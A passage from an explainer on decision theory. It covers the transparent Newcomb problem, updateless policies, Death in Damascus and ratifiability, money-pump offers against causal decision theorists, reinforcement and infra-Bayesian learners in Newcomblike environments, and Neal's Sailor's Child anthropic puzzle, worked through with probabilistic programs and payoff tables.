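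| Chance that the Being errs | Chance that she misreads the box | Both boxes are worth | One box is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | $11.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $10.90 | $10.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $6.00 | $10.00 |
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | $1.00 | $10.00 |

EDT recommends taking both boxes only if the Being's error is more than about nine times as likely as the agent's misreading the box. With Nozick's prizes the ratio has to be about 999, so against a 99% Being, EDT recommends leaving the thousand even if the chance that she has misread the box is only 1 in 50,000. The limit therefore doesn't determine what EDT recommends in the perfect version. For EDT to give a definite answer, a transparent problem should include some chance that the Being errs and specify how reliable the agent's eyesight is.

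### Choosing a policy

Unlike the absent-minded player in the three-point tree, the agent in front of transparent boxes can tell her decision points apart, so she could simply choose an act. But we can also ask which policy is best, where a policy now specifies one act for a full box and one for an empty box.

The simple rule for the Being fails here if the agent takes both boxes when the second is full and only the second when it is empty, because she does the opposite of whatever he predicts. If we add her policy to the program, an exact OBSERVE deletes every run. The noisy OBSERVE keeps a fifth of them, but the Being is wrong in all of those, even though he is meant to be 80% accurate. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, a graph of this setup contains a loop, because her choice depends on the prediction she sees and the prediction depends on her choice. The philosopher Christopher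 Meacham avoided the problem by banning such policies. The conditional rule avoids it without a ban, because the Being predicts only how she would respond to a full box, which does not depend on what he then puts in the box.

```
1  policy     ← any of the four policies, probability 1/4 each
2  prediction ← the policy's act for a full box with 4/5, the other act with 1/5
3  box        ← full if prediction = one, empty if prediction = both
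4  choice     ← the policy's act for that box
5  outcome    ← as before
6  OBSERVE(policy = the one we are evaluating)
7  RETURN(outcome)
```

| If the box is full | If it is empty | Chance of a full box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.8 | 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $1 = $8.20 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.8 | 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $0 = $8.00 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.2 | 0.2 × $11 + 0.8 × $1 = $3.00 |
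| Take both | Take one | 0.2 | 0.2 × $11 + 0.8 × $0 = $2.20 |

The ex ante optimal policy is to leave the dollar beside a full box and take it beside an empty one. This beats always taking both whenever the Being's accuracy is above 10/19 (about 52.6%). The second row shows the result of following the recommendation from Di Lavore and Román's model whatever the boxes contain. Doing so costs 20 cents because leaving the dollar beside an empty box gains nothing.

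Choosing among policies is not enough to produce this result. If we add OBSERVE(box = full) before line 7, both policies that leave the dollar pay $10 and both that take it pay $11. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that an agent must evaluate her whole decision rule and also stop conditioning on what she has seen if she is to act as she would have wanted to commit herself to acting. They call theories that do this updateless. On their analysis, updateless versions of EDT, CDT and functional decision theory all leave the dollar beside a full box, while versions that condition on the observation all take it. Functional decision theory's distinctive graph, with arrows from the output of a procedure, therefore makes no difference here.

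*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) notes that under CDT, which policy is best beforehand also depends on the earlier standpoint one takes and on how the predictor works. Suppose the agent chooses her policy after the Being has filled the box but before she looks, so her policy can no longer affect the box. Let q be her credence that the box is full. Always taking both is again worth 10q + 1, while leaving the dollar only if the box is full is worth 10q + (1 − q) = 9q + 1, so CDT now recommends always taking both. To get the $8.20 policy from CDT, we have to place the choice of policy before the prediction and draw a causal arrow from the policy to the prediction. Updateless EDT doesn't need this arrow, because the agent's policy is evidence about the prediction whether she chooses it before or after the prediction is made.

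### A visible dollar

Imagine 1,000 people with each of the two policies that matter:

| Policy | See a full box | They leave with | See an empty box | They leave with | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the dollar if the box is full | 800 | $10 | 200 | $1 | $8.20 |
| Always take both | 200 | $11 | 800 | $1 | $3.00 |

People who always take both boxes do at least as well as the others whether the box they see is full or empty, though they do much worse overall. Both camps accept every number in the table but disagree about whether someone who sees a full box should still care about the last column.

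The case for the updateless policy starts from the fact that followers of EDT and CDT would both sign a binding contract, offered in advance, to leave the smaller prize when the other box is full. With Nozick's prizes and a Being that predicts with 99% accuracy, MacDermott and colleagues put the expected winnings at $990,010 with the contract and $11,000 without it. But *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* observes that an evidential agent could commit herself only if she fully understood the situation, and had the chance to commit, before she learned what the boxes contained. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent who predictably behaves as if she had signed gets the same results without a contract, so a theory of rational choice should tell her to behave that way.

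They add an argument against EDT based on the value of information. Blindfolded, an evidential agent takes one box and expects $8. If she is going to look, she knows she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so she expects $3. She would therefore pay up to $5 not to see inside the box, provided the Being forecasts what she will do blindfolded. Everitt, Leike and Hutter make the decision to look an explicit move in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), where the agent first chooses whether to look into the opaque box and then chooses which boxes to take. An updateless agent has no reason to avoid looking, and looking earns her the extra 20 cents in the policy table. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likewise counts better performance with more information as an advantage of functional decision theory. A causal decision theorist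 takes both boxes with or without the blindfold, so she would pay nothing for it and the argument does not apply to her.

Someone who takes the dollar replies that all of this was relevant earlier. She now sees $11 and can only choose whether to leave with all of it. If her disposition to leave the dollar led the Being to fill the box, taking the dollar now won't empty it. The updateless answer is that a person who reasons like this never had that disposition, and the Being usually notices. Yudkowsky and Soares write that such an agent finds an empty box "in 99 cases out of 100", but she knows she isn't in one of those cases because she can see that her box is full.

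A causal decision theorist can accept that committing herself beforehand to one-boxing would have been rational. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that rationality can require one thing in advance and another at the time. They object that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if, by its own standards, its followers should replace it at the first opportunity. But the reason to replace it here is to influence a predictor who rewards a certain disposition, and that reward doesn't show that the acts the disposition leads to are rational. The objection would be serious if the theory required people to change a belief they had good reason to hold.

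Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, support two-boxing in the original problem with a principle that ties rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value, meaning the value an act would in fact have, whether or not the agent can work it out. The agent doesn't know how much either act would pay in the original problem, but in the transparent version she can see how much is in each box, so a principle of this kind leaves little doubt that she should take both.

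Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Nobody can make her pay once she arrives, and dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Under both EDT and CDT, she would not pay after arriving, so she cannot honestly promise to, and the driver leaves her behind. Many people think she should pay, yet the payoffs and the prediction are exactly those of the transparent-box problem, with arrival in the city in place of the full box.

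Her promise to someone who saved her life makes the comparison less decisive. If she cares about keeping it, her utilities should reflect that, and paying may then be rational even under CDT. If we stipulate that she cares only about money, paying becomes as odd as leaving the dollar, and someone who takes both boxes can hold that she should keep the money in both cases.

Agreeing on a measure of performance would not end the argument either. Sjölander's measure favours leaving the dollar by $8.20 to $3, but someone who takes the dollar can reply, like a two-boxer in the original problem, that Sjölander's policy-maker acts before the Being does and she acts afterwards. That reply is weaker if the Being predicts by simulating people in front of a full box, because she could then be the simulation, as in Neal's cases.

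## Death in Damascus and choices that undermine themselves

In the standard Newcomb problem, causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent's credence about the Being's prediction, because taking both is always better by the small prize. Gibbard and Harper also described a case where CDT's advice depends on that credence, which in turn depends on what the agent is inclined to do.

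A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man that he will come for him tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

To make this a decision problem, suppose the man knows how Death works. Death writes an appointment book weeks ahead, based on highly reliable predictions. The man dies if the book lists the city where he will be tomorrow, and survives if it lists the other. Nothing he does tonight changes the book, but going to either city is strong evidence that the book lists that city.

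### Tossing a coin against Death

In their draft, Di Lavore and Román let the man toss a coin to decide where to go, an option the story does not mention.

```
1  plan     ← uniform{flee, stay, toss}
2  death    ← case plan of
                flee ↦ Aleppo
                stay ↦ Damascus
                toss ↦ Aleppo or Damascus, probability 1/2 each
3  location ← case plan of
                flee ↦ Aleppo
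                stay ↦ Damascus
                toss ↦ Aleppo or Damascus, probability 1/2 each
4  outcome  ← dies if death = location, otherwise lives
5  OBSERVE(plan = flee), OBSERVE(plan = stay) or OBSERVE(plan = toss)
6  RETURN(outcome)
```

| Plan observed | Left after line 5 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Flee | 1/3 dies | 0 |
| Stay | 1/3 dies | 0 |
| Toss | 1/6 dies + 1/6 lives | 1/2 |

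EDT therefore recommends tossing the coin. This result depends on the last case of line 2, where Death foresees that the man will toss a coin but not how it will land, so Death has to pick a city at random.

The draft's version of line 3 also lists an input called "coin" that no earlier line introduces. Suppose we add the missing line, coin ← uniform{Aleppo, Damascus}, and send the man to the city it selects. If Death's line still makes its own draw, nothing changes. If Death's line uses the same coin, Death foresees the result as well as the toss, and the man dies whatever he does. If Death foresees the result with probability a, the man survives with probability 1 − a.

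If the coin is biased, line 2 makes Death oddly bad at catching the man. Suppose the coin sends the man to Aleppo with probability b. If Death picks his own city with even odds, the man survives half the time for any b. A coin that sends him to Aleppo 99 times in 100 therefore saves him half the time, although simply going to Aleppo is certain death. If Death instead knew the bias and went to the likelier city, the man's chance of survival would be the smaller of b and 1 − b, which is highest for a fair coin.

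### Why CDT cannot settle on a city

Setting the coin aside, let d be the man's credence that Death will be in Damascus. Intervening on his journey doesn't alter the book, so under CDT his chance of survival is d if he flees and 1 − d if he stays. If he thinks Death is probably in Damascus, CDT favours fleeing. But once he notices that he is about to flee, he should expect the book to name Aleppo, so d drops below 1/2 and CDT favours staying. As he leans towards staying, d rises again. In Newcomb's problem the agent's credence also changes as she deliberates, but CDT's ranking of her acts stays the same.

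*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses the standard term "ratifiable" for a choice that CDT still judges optimal under the beliefs the agent would have if she knew she was going to make it. Only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, and neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus.

One causalist response is that CDT has no verdict in such cases, but then it is not a general theory of rational choice. James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius instead build on Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation as a process that takes time. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain their approach with a version in which survival is worth $1,000, fleeing costs $1 and Death is a perfect predictor. Suppose the man starts out 90% confident that he will stay:

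1. He values staying at 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing at 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899.
2. He considers himself rational, so discovering that fleeing looks better is evidence that he will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo.
3. He becomes somewhat more confident that he will flee, without becoming certain, and calculates the values again.
4. He repeats this until the calculation gives him no reason to change his credences.

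If s is his credence that he will stay, he stops deliberating when 1,000(1 − s) = 1,000s − 1, which gives s = 0.5005. Each city is then worth $499.50 to him. If fleeing were free, he would stop at s = 0.5.

At that point the man knows what to believe but still has to choose a city. According to Levinstein and Soares, Joyce permits either city, while Arntzenius thinks that CDT settles only what the man should believe. If the man can randomise in his head, he will want to use the same odds, since any others would again make one city look better. But Levinstein and Soares stipulate that Death can foresee the result of this mental coin, which is random only from the man's point of view. Neal gives the example of someone who chooses according to whether the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She doesn't know the answer until she works it out, but a predictor who simulates her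 thoughts might.

So the man dies in either case, and just under half the time he also pays a dollar to go to Aleppo. Deliberation makes his beliefs about his own choice consistent but doesn't improve his prospects. He values each city at $499.50 even though, if he trusts Death's record, he knows he will be dead tomorrow.

### Paying for an unpredictable coin

Arif Ahmed found a sharper case, in which fleeing is now free and a stranger offers the man a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether he buys the coin but not how it lands.

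| | Buy the coin | Don't buy it |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $499 | $0 |
| CDT | $499 | At least $500 |

The two theories give the coin the same value and differ only in the value they give to keeping the dollar. Under CDT, the values of staying and fleeing add up to $1,000 whatever the man believes, so the better option is always worth at least $500. Tossing a free coin would be ratifiable, because a man who knew he was going to toss it would think both cities equally dangerous and would lose nothing by tossing. Tossing is not ratifiable if the coin costs anything, because he could then pick a city for free and, according to CDT, have the same chance of survival.

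Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed causal decision theorists would refuse the coin, though they allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it. Their own functional decision theory recommends buying it. If the man's decision procedure output "Aleppo", Death would be in Aleppo, so only the random coin can put the two in different cities. In the version without a coin, functional decision theory recommends staying in Damascus and saving the dollar, since he dies either way.

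They then construct a case in which every standard version of CDT gives the same advice, whatever its account of deliberation. The man can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets a conversation with the gods, worth $1,501 to him.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
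| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Each city has a higher payoff than the mountain in every column, so CDT rules the mountain out. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so the mountain is worth $500 and each city nothing. EDT and functional decision theory therefore both recommend the mountain. If Death instead predicts each option correctly with probability a, a city is worth 1,000(1 − a) and the mountain 501a − 1, so EDT still recommends the mountain if a is above about 67%.

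Levinstein and Soares consider their cases better evidence than Newcomb's problem because the right answers seem less controversial. That is plausible for the coin case. But Olympus has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with a dominated act that is evidence of a better payoff. Someone who takes both boxes because that act is dominant has the same reason to stay off the mountain.

In Joyce's Murder Lesion, a citizen is deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, which is worth −30. Of those without it, 10% shoot and always hit, which is worth 10. Not shooting is worth 0. CDT initially values shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so a citizen who is sure she will shoot values it at about −17. If she is sure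 she will not, her credence in the lesion falls to 1/19 and shooting is worth about 8. Whichever choice she is sure of, CDT then favors the other, so neither is ratifiable.

Deliberation ends when her credence in the lesion is 1/4 and both acts are worth 0. With the rates in the story, her credence that she will shoot is then 9/28, or about 32%. Levinstein and Soares conclude in their preprint that causal decision theorists will shoot with probability 25% however strong the correlation is, but 25% is the credence in the lesion, which equals the credence in shooting if the correlation is perfect.

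Functional decision theory does no better here when judged by average results. In the version of the case that Levinstein and Soares analyze, it recommends shooting. They concede that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but they attribute this to factors outside the theory's control, just as two-boxers do when they find the box empty in Newcomb's problem.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

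A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 can say she made the best of a bad situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which she chose to lose money when she could have walked away without a loss. In their "Adversarial Offer", a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

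| She predicted | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | Empty | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | Empty |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Any box he buys contains the $3 only if she was wrong, so on average he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT therefore recommends buying neither. CDT uses the credences he has about the boxes before taking his own choice into account. At least one box is full in every row, so his credences that each is full add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 1/2. Buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying it.

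The seller doesn't need to be especially good at predicting. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can replace the $3 with any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, the range is $2 to about $2.22.

A causal decision theorist himself expects a loss as soon as he has paid. Once he knows which box he bought, he thinks it is probably empty and worth less than a dollar, and he knew beforehand that he would think so. This answers the objection that the loss exists only under EDT's way of calculating expectations, which he rejects. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem never regrets her choice as this buyer does.

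Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction but before showing the buyer the boxes on Tuesday, the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer treats his Tuesday choice like any other event he can forecast. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20, although he would have lost nothing by declining both the cancellation and the boxes. This is a Dutch book, a set of offers that an agent accepts one at a time and that together guarantee him a loss.

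CDT is also inconsistent over time in Newcomb's problem, where it recommends committing to one box before the Being examines the agent but taking both afterwards. EDT is inconsistent in the same way when the boxes are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept both inconsistencies as defensible because the agent's situation changes in between. In the first case she loses her influence over the box's contents, and in the second she sees them. No such change occurs between Monday and Tuesday, so CDT's inconsistency there comes only from treating a present choice differently from a future one.

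### Can the buyer make himself unpredictable?

If the buyer tosses a coin that the seller cannot predict, he finds $3 half the time and gains $0.50 on average, provided that she has filled one of the boxes. CDT permits the coin toss only when he is indifferent between the boxes, and even then does not rate it above choosing a box directly, so a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT and still loses. Oesterheld and Conitzer also think that total unpredictability is unrealistic to expect of people, let alone of a program whose code the seller can read. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, over about 2.2 million rounds, reportedly won 61% more than it lost.

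The seller can also penalise the buyer for tossing a coin. If she does this by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss, a buyer who thinks she has predicted one will expect both boxes to be empty and buy nothing. She does better to watch him and empty both boxes if she sees him toss. Tossing then causes the loss, so CDT rejects it and he faces the original offer again.

Nozick similarly protected the Being by leaving the second box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds this rule unmotivated and compares it to punishing people for using logarithms while they deliberate. But he shows that without it, randomising can spoil the problem. Suppose half of all choosers take one box with probability 0.8, the other half do so with probability 0.2, and the Being can tell the groups apart. If the Being predicts each group's likelier act, it is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80%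 of two-boxers. But someone who has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8 can work out, before she randomises, that her second box is full. Her eventual choice is then no evidence about what the box contains, so under EDT she should take both.

Neal also describes a milder rule from Scott Aaronson, under which a Being who expects someone to take one box with probability p fills the second box with probability p. EDT then recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, so they still disagree even though the Being can be right as little as half the time.

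If the buyer cannot hide, CDT may need changing. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version under which the buyer follows on Tuesday the policy they would have chosen on Monday. This avoids the Dutch book, because declining both offers is better than paying to cancel, but it makes no difference to the single offer on Tuesday. It also makes the answer depend on irrelevant details. Suppose a chooser happened to decide, the day before the Being examined her, whether to eat a peppermint. That decision would give her an earlier point from which to choose a policy, so she would have to take one box.

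A more promising change is to drop the assumption that the buyer has one exact credence for each box. He could keep a set of probability distributions, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is, and judge each purchase by the distribution that is worst for it. Both purchases then look worse than buying nothing, so he buys neither box. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better by the amount of the small prize under every distribution in the set.

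### Environments that respond to a policy

Aaronson's Being responds to the probability with which someone takes one box, not to her actual choice. Such an environment is policy-dependent, meaning that its rewards or next state depend on the agent's policy as well as her actions. Most work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, assumes that the environment is not policy-dependent.

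Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied what happens to value-based learners when that assumption fails. These learners estimate how much reward each action brings and favour the actions with the highest estimates. The paper proves that if such a learner converges to a policy, that policy is ratifiable, meaning it includes only actions that are optimal given the policy itself.

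A calculation for the $1 and $10 boxes shows why. Suppose a learner takes one box with probability p, and Aaronson's Being knows p. The second box is then full in a fraction p of the rounds, whether the learner takes one box or both. The learner's payoff estimates therefore approach 10p dollars for one box and 10p + 1 for both. Taking both looks a dollar better at every p, so the learner drifts towards always taking both, in effect learning to follow CDT. It ends up with $1 a round, when always taking one box would have earned it $10.

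In Death in Damascus, the best policy and the ratifiable one can be different mixtures. Suppose survival is worth $1,000, fleeing costs $400, and Death goes to Damascus with the same probability s that the policy assigns to staying.

| Probability of staying, s | Staying is worth | Fleeing is worth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $400 | $200 | $320 |
| 0.7 | $300 | $300 | $300 |

The policy with s = 0.6 has the highest average, but a learner using it would get more reward from staying and so would move away from that policy. Only s = 0.7 is ratifiable, and a learner may not reach even that, because when it stays slightly too often, fleeing becomes more rewarding and it can overshoot in the other direction. Bell and colleagues showed that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some cases a learner normally cannot converge to it and so never settles on any policy.

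### Infra-Bayesian agents

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out infra-Bayesianism, which combines policy-dependence with the worst-case reasoning that would protect the box buyer. It is meant for agents whose environment is too complex for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept reinforcement learner of this kind, for simple problems in which the state doesn't change.

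Their agent separates ordinary uncertainty, which it averages over, from Knightian uncertainty, where it has no grounds for assigning probabilities. It stores a set of evaluators. Each consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b, and values a reward function f at

λ · E(f) + b,

where E(f) is the average of f under μ. A policy is worth what the least favourable evaluator gives it, and the agent picks the policy with the highest such value.

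The offset b matters when the agent learns something. An OBSERVE line deletes the cases that did not happen. The infra-Bayesian update also deletes them, but adds their expected reward to b. Suppose a fair coin pays 4 on heads and on tails leads to a choice worth f. Before the toss, the prospect is worth 2 + f/2. After tails, the scale is 1/2 and the offset is 2, so the value is still 2 + f/2. The agent then rescales all its evaluators together. With a single evaluator, the update reduces to ordinary conditioning, but with several, the offsets can affect which is worst. The updateless agent facing transparent boxes likewise keeps counting cases that she can see did not happen.

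For Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues use the $1 and $10 prizes. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor expects one box with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The policy earns 10q on average from the second box and 1 − p from the first, which adds up to

p(20α − 11) + 11 − 10α.

The coefficient of p changes sign at α = 0.55, the break-even accuracy from the sampling programs. The best policy is to always take one box above this accuracy and to always take both below it. At α = 0.8, taking one box earns $8 and taking both earns $3, as before. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each level of accuracy.

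This result does not depend on worst-case reasoning, because Aryal and colleagues give the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, which leaves it nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty. The agent takes one box because the formula makes the prediction depend on the policy. The cautious buyer considers a set of distributions but takes both boxes, because none of those distributions changes with his choice. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent picks the best act "for the correct reason", whereas EDT picks it without modelling the causal structure. But they wrote that structure into the environment, and EDT gives the same answer when it conditions on the policy. A two-boxer who faces boxes that are already full would accept the arithmetic but dispute the formula. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus,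 where the agent has to randomise.

The worst-case rule makes a difference in their other experiments, which use two-armed bandits, where the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown chances of a reward. In one experiment, the first lever gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change at every step. The agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and would keep pulling it even if the first lever had given more rewards for a long time. The Bayesian agents that it beats in the worst case each started certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second lever.

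In another experiment, one lever pays with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the lever that pays more often occasionally costs 1,000. Regret is how much less an agent earns, in expectation, than one that knew the true world. The Bayesian agents in the table always pull the lever with the higher estimated value.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
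|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior and no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian agent has. The implementation handles only finite sets of outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and its guarantees allow regret to grow linearly with the number of rounds. The implementation also does not yet plan over several steps, so it could not represent the buyer's choice on Monday about what he will face on Tuesday.

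## The Sailor's Child and its rival programs

In the Sailor's Child problem, a coin toss helped decide whether the agent would be born, so her own existence may be evidence about the coin. The man in Damascus and the buyer of boxes, by contrast, would have existed whatever Death or the seller had predicted. The sailor's child only has to state a credence, not choose an act, so EDT and CDT cannot give conflicting recommendations.

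Radford Neal (2006) presents the Sailor's Child problem in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. A Sailor travels regularly between two ports, and in each he stays with a woman who wants a child by him. He is reluctant, but eventually tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If it lands tails, he will have one with each woman. If it lands heads, he will have only one, with the woman whose port comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*. He considers this fair because he owns the book but has never read it. Suppose you are this Sailor's child. You know how he made the decision, but neither you nor your mother knows whether he had a child with the other woman, and you have no copy of the guide. What is the probability that you are his only child?

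Neal devised the story because of Sleeping Beauty, where the experimenters erase the woman's memory between wakings. Someone puzzled by that case can't easily tell whether the difficulty lies in the amnesia or in reasoning from one's own existence. Nobody in the Sailor's story forgets anything, and all of it could really happen, so Neal expects it to have a clear answer. His is 1/3. (He also holds that the two problems are equivalent, which is a separate question.)

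### A child in port A

Di Lavore and colleagues call the ports A and B, suppose that you live in A, and write:

```
1  coin  ← uniform{heads, tails}
2  guide ← uniform{A, B}                 the port listed first
3  ports ← case (coin, guide) of
             (heads, A) ↦ {A}
             (heads, B) ↦ {B}
             (tails, A) ↦ {A, B}
             (tails, B) ↦ {A, B}
4  OBSERVE(A ∈ ports)
5  RETURN(coin)
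```

| After line | Possibilities left, as (coin, guide) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 (heads, A) + 1/4 (heads, B) + 1/4 (tails, A) + 1/4 (tails, B) | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 (heads, A) + 1/4 (tails, A) + 1/4 (tails, B) | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1/4 heads + 1/2 tails | 3/4 |

If you live in A, line 4 deletes (heads, B), the only case in which the Sailor has no child there. The validity is 3/4, and rescaling gives a probability of 1/3 that you are an only child. If you live in B, the line deletes (heads, A) instead, and the answer is the same.

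Counting confirms the figure. Among 400 such Sailors, 100 have a child only in A, 100 have a child only in B, and 200 have a child in each port. There are therefore 300 children in A, 100 of whom have no sibling.

### Programs that answer one half

Without line 4, the program returns the coin as it was tossed, and the answer is 1/2. Observing only that the Sailor has a child gives the same answer. He has at least one child however the coin lands, so OBSERVE(ports ≠ ∅) deletes nothing.

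Another program does use the fact that you live in A, but treats you as one of his children drawn at random. It replaces line 4 with two lines:

```
4a  me ← uniform(ports)
4b  OBSERVE(me = A)
```

If the coin landed heads, there is only one child to draw. If it landed tails, the child in A is drawn half the time. This leaves a probability of 1/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so the answer is again 1/2.

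Finally, if you get hold of the guide and find your port listed first, you add OBSERVE(guide = A) to the original program. This leaves two outcomes, (heads, A) and (tails, A), each with weight 1/4, so the probability of heads is also 1/2 here. Neal accepts this answer because a child in the port listed first would have been born however the coin landed.

| Observation | What "you are this child" is taken to mean | Validity | Only child |
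|---|---|---|---|
| A ∈ ports | The Sailor has a child in A | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| None | The Sailor has a child somewhere | 1 | 1/2 |
| me = A, after a random draw | A randomly drawn child of the Sailor lives in A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| guide = A and A ∈ ports | The Sailor has a child in A, the port listed first | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The random draw would be the right program if a reporter had tracked down the Sailor, picked one of his children at random and come to you. Tails would make you twice as likely to be born, but once born you would be only half as likely to be picked, so the two effects cancel. Nobody draws a child in Neal's story, so the program adds an observation protocol that the story does not include.

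The two programs that use your port also disagree about what you should think after reading the guide:

| | Before reading it | A is first | B is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sailor has a child in A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A randomly drawn child lives in A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |

Someone who starts with a credence of 1/2 in heads because of the random draw has to raise it to 2/3 on finding A listed first. She then thinks a fair coin probably landed heads, although she would have been born either way. This makes sense with the reporter in the story, since after tails he might have visited the other child, but it is hard to defend without him.

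### Asking your mother

Neal suggests asking your mother if you doubt that the probability of heads is 1/3. She existed before the toss and would have existed whatever the result. She had a 1/2 chance of having the sailor's child if the coin landed heads and was certain to have one if it landed tails, so once she has the child, her credence in heads should be 1/3. If she had not had one, she would have known that the coin landed heads. Her average credence after finding out is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, which equals her credence beforehand, as it should.

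You and she know the same things about the Sailor. Neal holds that people who share all their information and reason well should agree about matters of fact, so you should say 1/3 too. He uses such "companions", real or imaginary, throughout the paper to test rules for reasoning about one's own existence.

A halfer can reply that you and your mother are in different positions, because she could have found herself without the child, but you could never have found that you did not exist. The reply has some force, since the Monty Hall problem shows that what someone could have observed can matter as much as what they did observe. But the halfer must then say that your mother, after hearing all your reasoning and agreeing with you on every fact, is right to say 1/3 while you are right to say 1/2 about the same toss.

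### Self-sampling and self-indication

Philosophers usually discuss such cases in terms of two principles. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), as Nick Bostrom formulated it, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself as belonging to. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should take your own existence as evidence that there are many observers rather than few. To apply SIA, you multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies, then rescale.

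With the Sailor's children as the reference class, SSA without SIA is the random-draw program. To add SIA, we change where the draw comes from:

| SSA alone | SSA with SIA |
|---|---|
| me ← uniform(ports) | me ← uniform{A, B} |
| | OBSERVE(me ∈ ports) |
| OBSERVE(me = A) | OBSERVE(me = A) |

The program on the left draws a child from those who exist. The one on the right draws from all the children who might have existed, and an extra line then conditions on the drawn child existing. This removes half of the heads cases and none of the tails cases, leaving a weight of 1/4 on heads and 1/2 on tails. The probability of heads is therefore 1/3 before you observe your port, and observing it does not change that.

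Under SSA alone, the answer depends on who else belongs to the reference class. If the class also contains N people who exist however the coin lands, the probability that you are an only child is (N + 2)/(3N + 4). This is 1/2 if the class contains only the Sailor's children, 2/5 if it also includes the two women, and almost exactly 1/3 if it includes everybody on Earth. Neal objects that choosing a reference class is, if anything, an ethical judgement about who counts, and that such a judgement should not affect beliefs about matters of fact.

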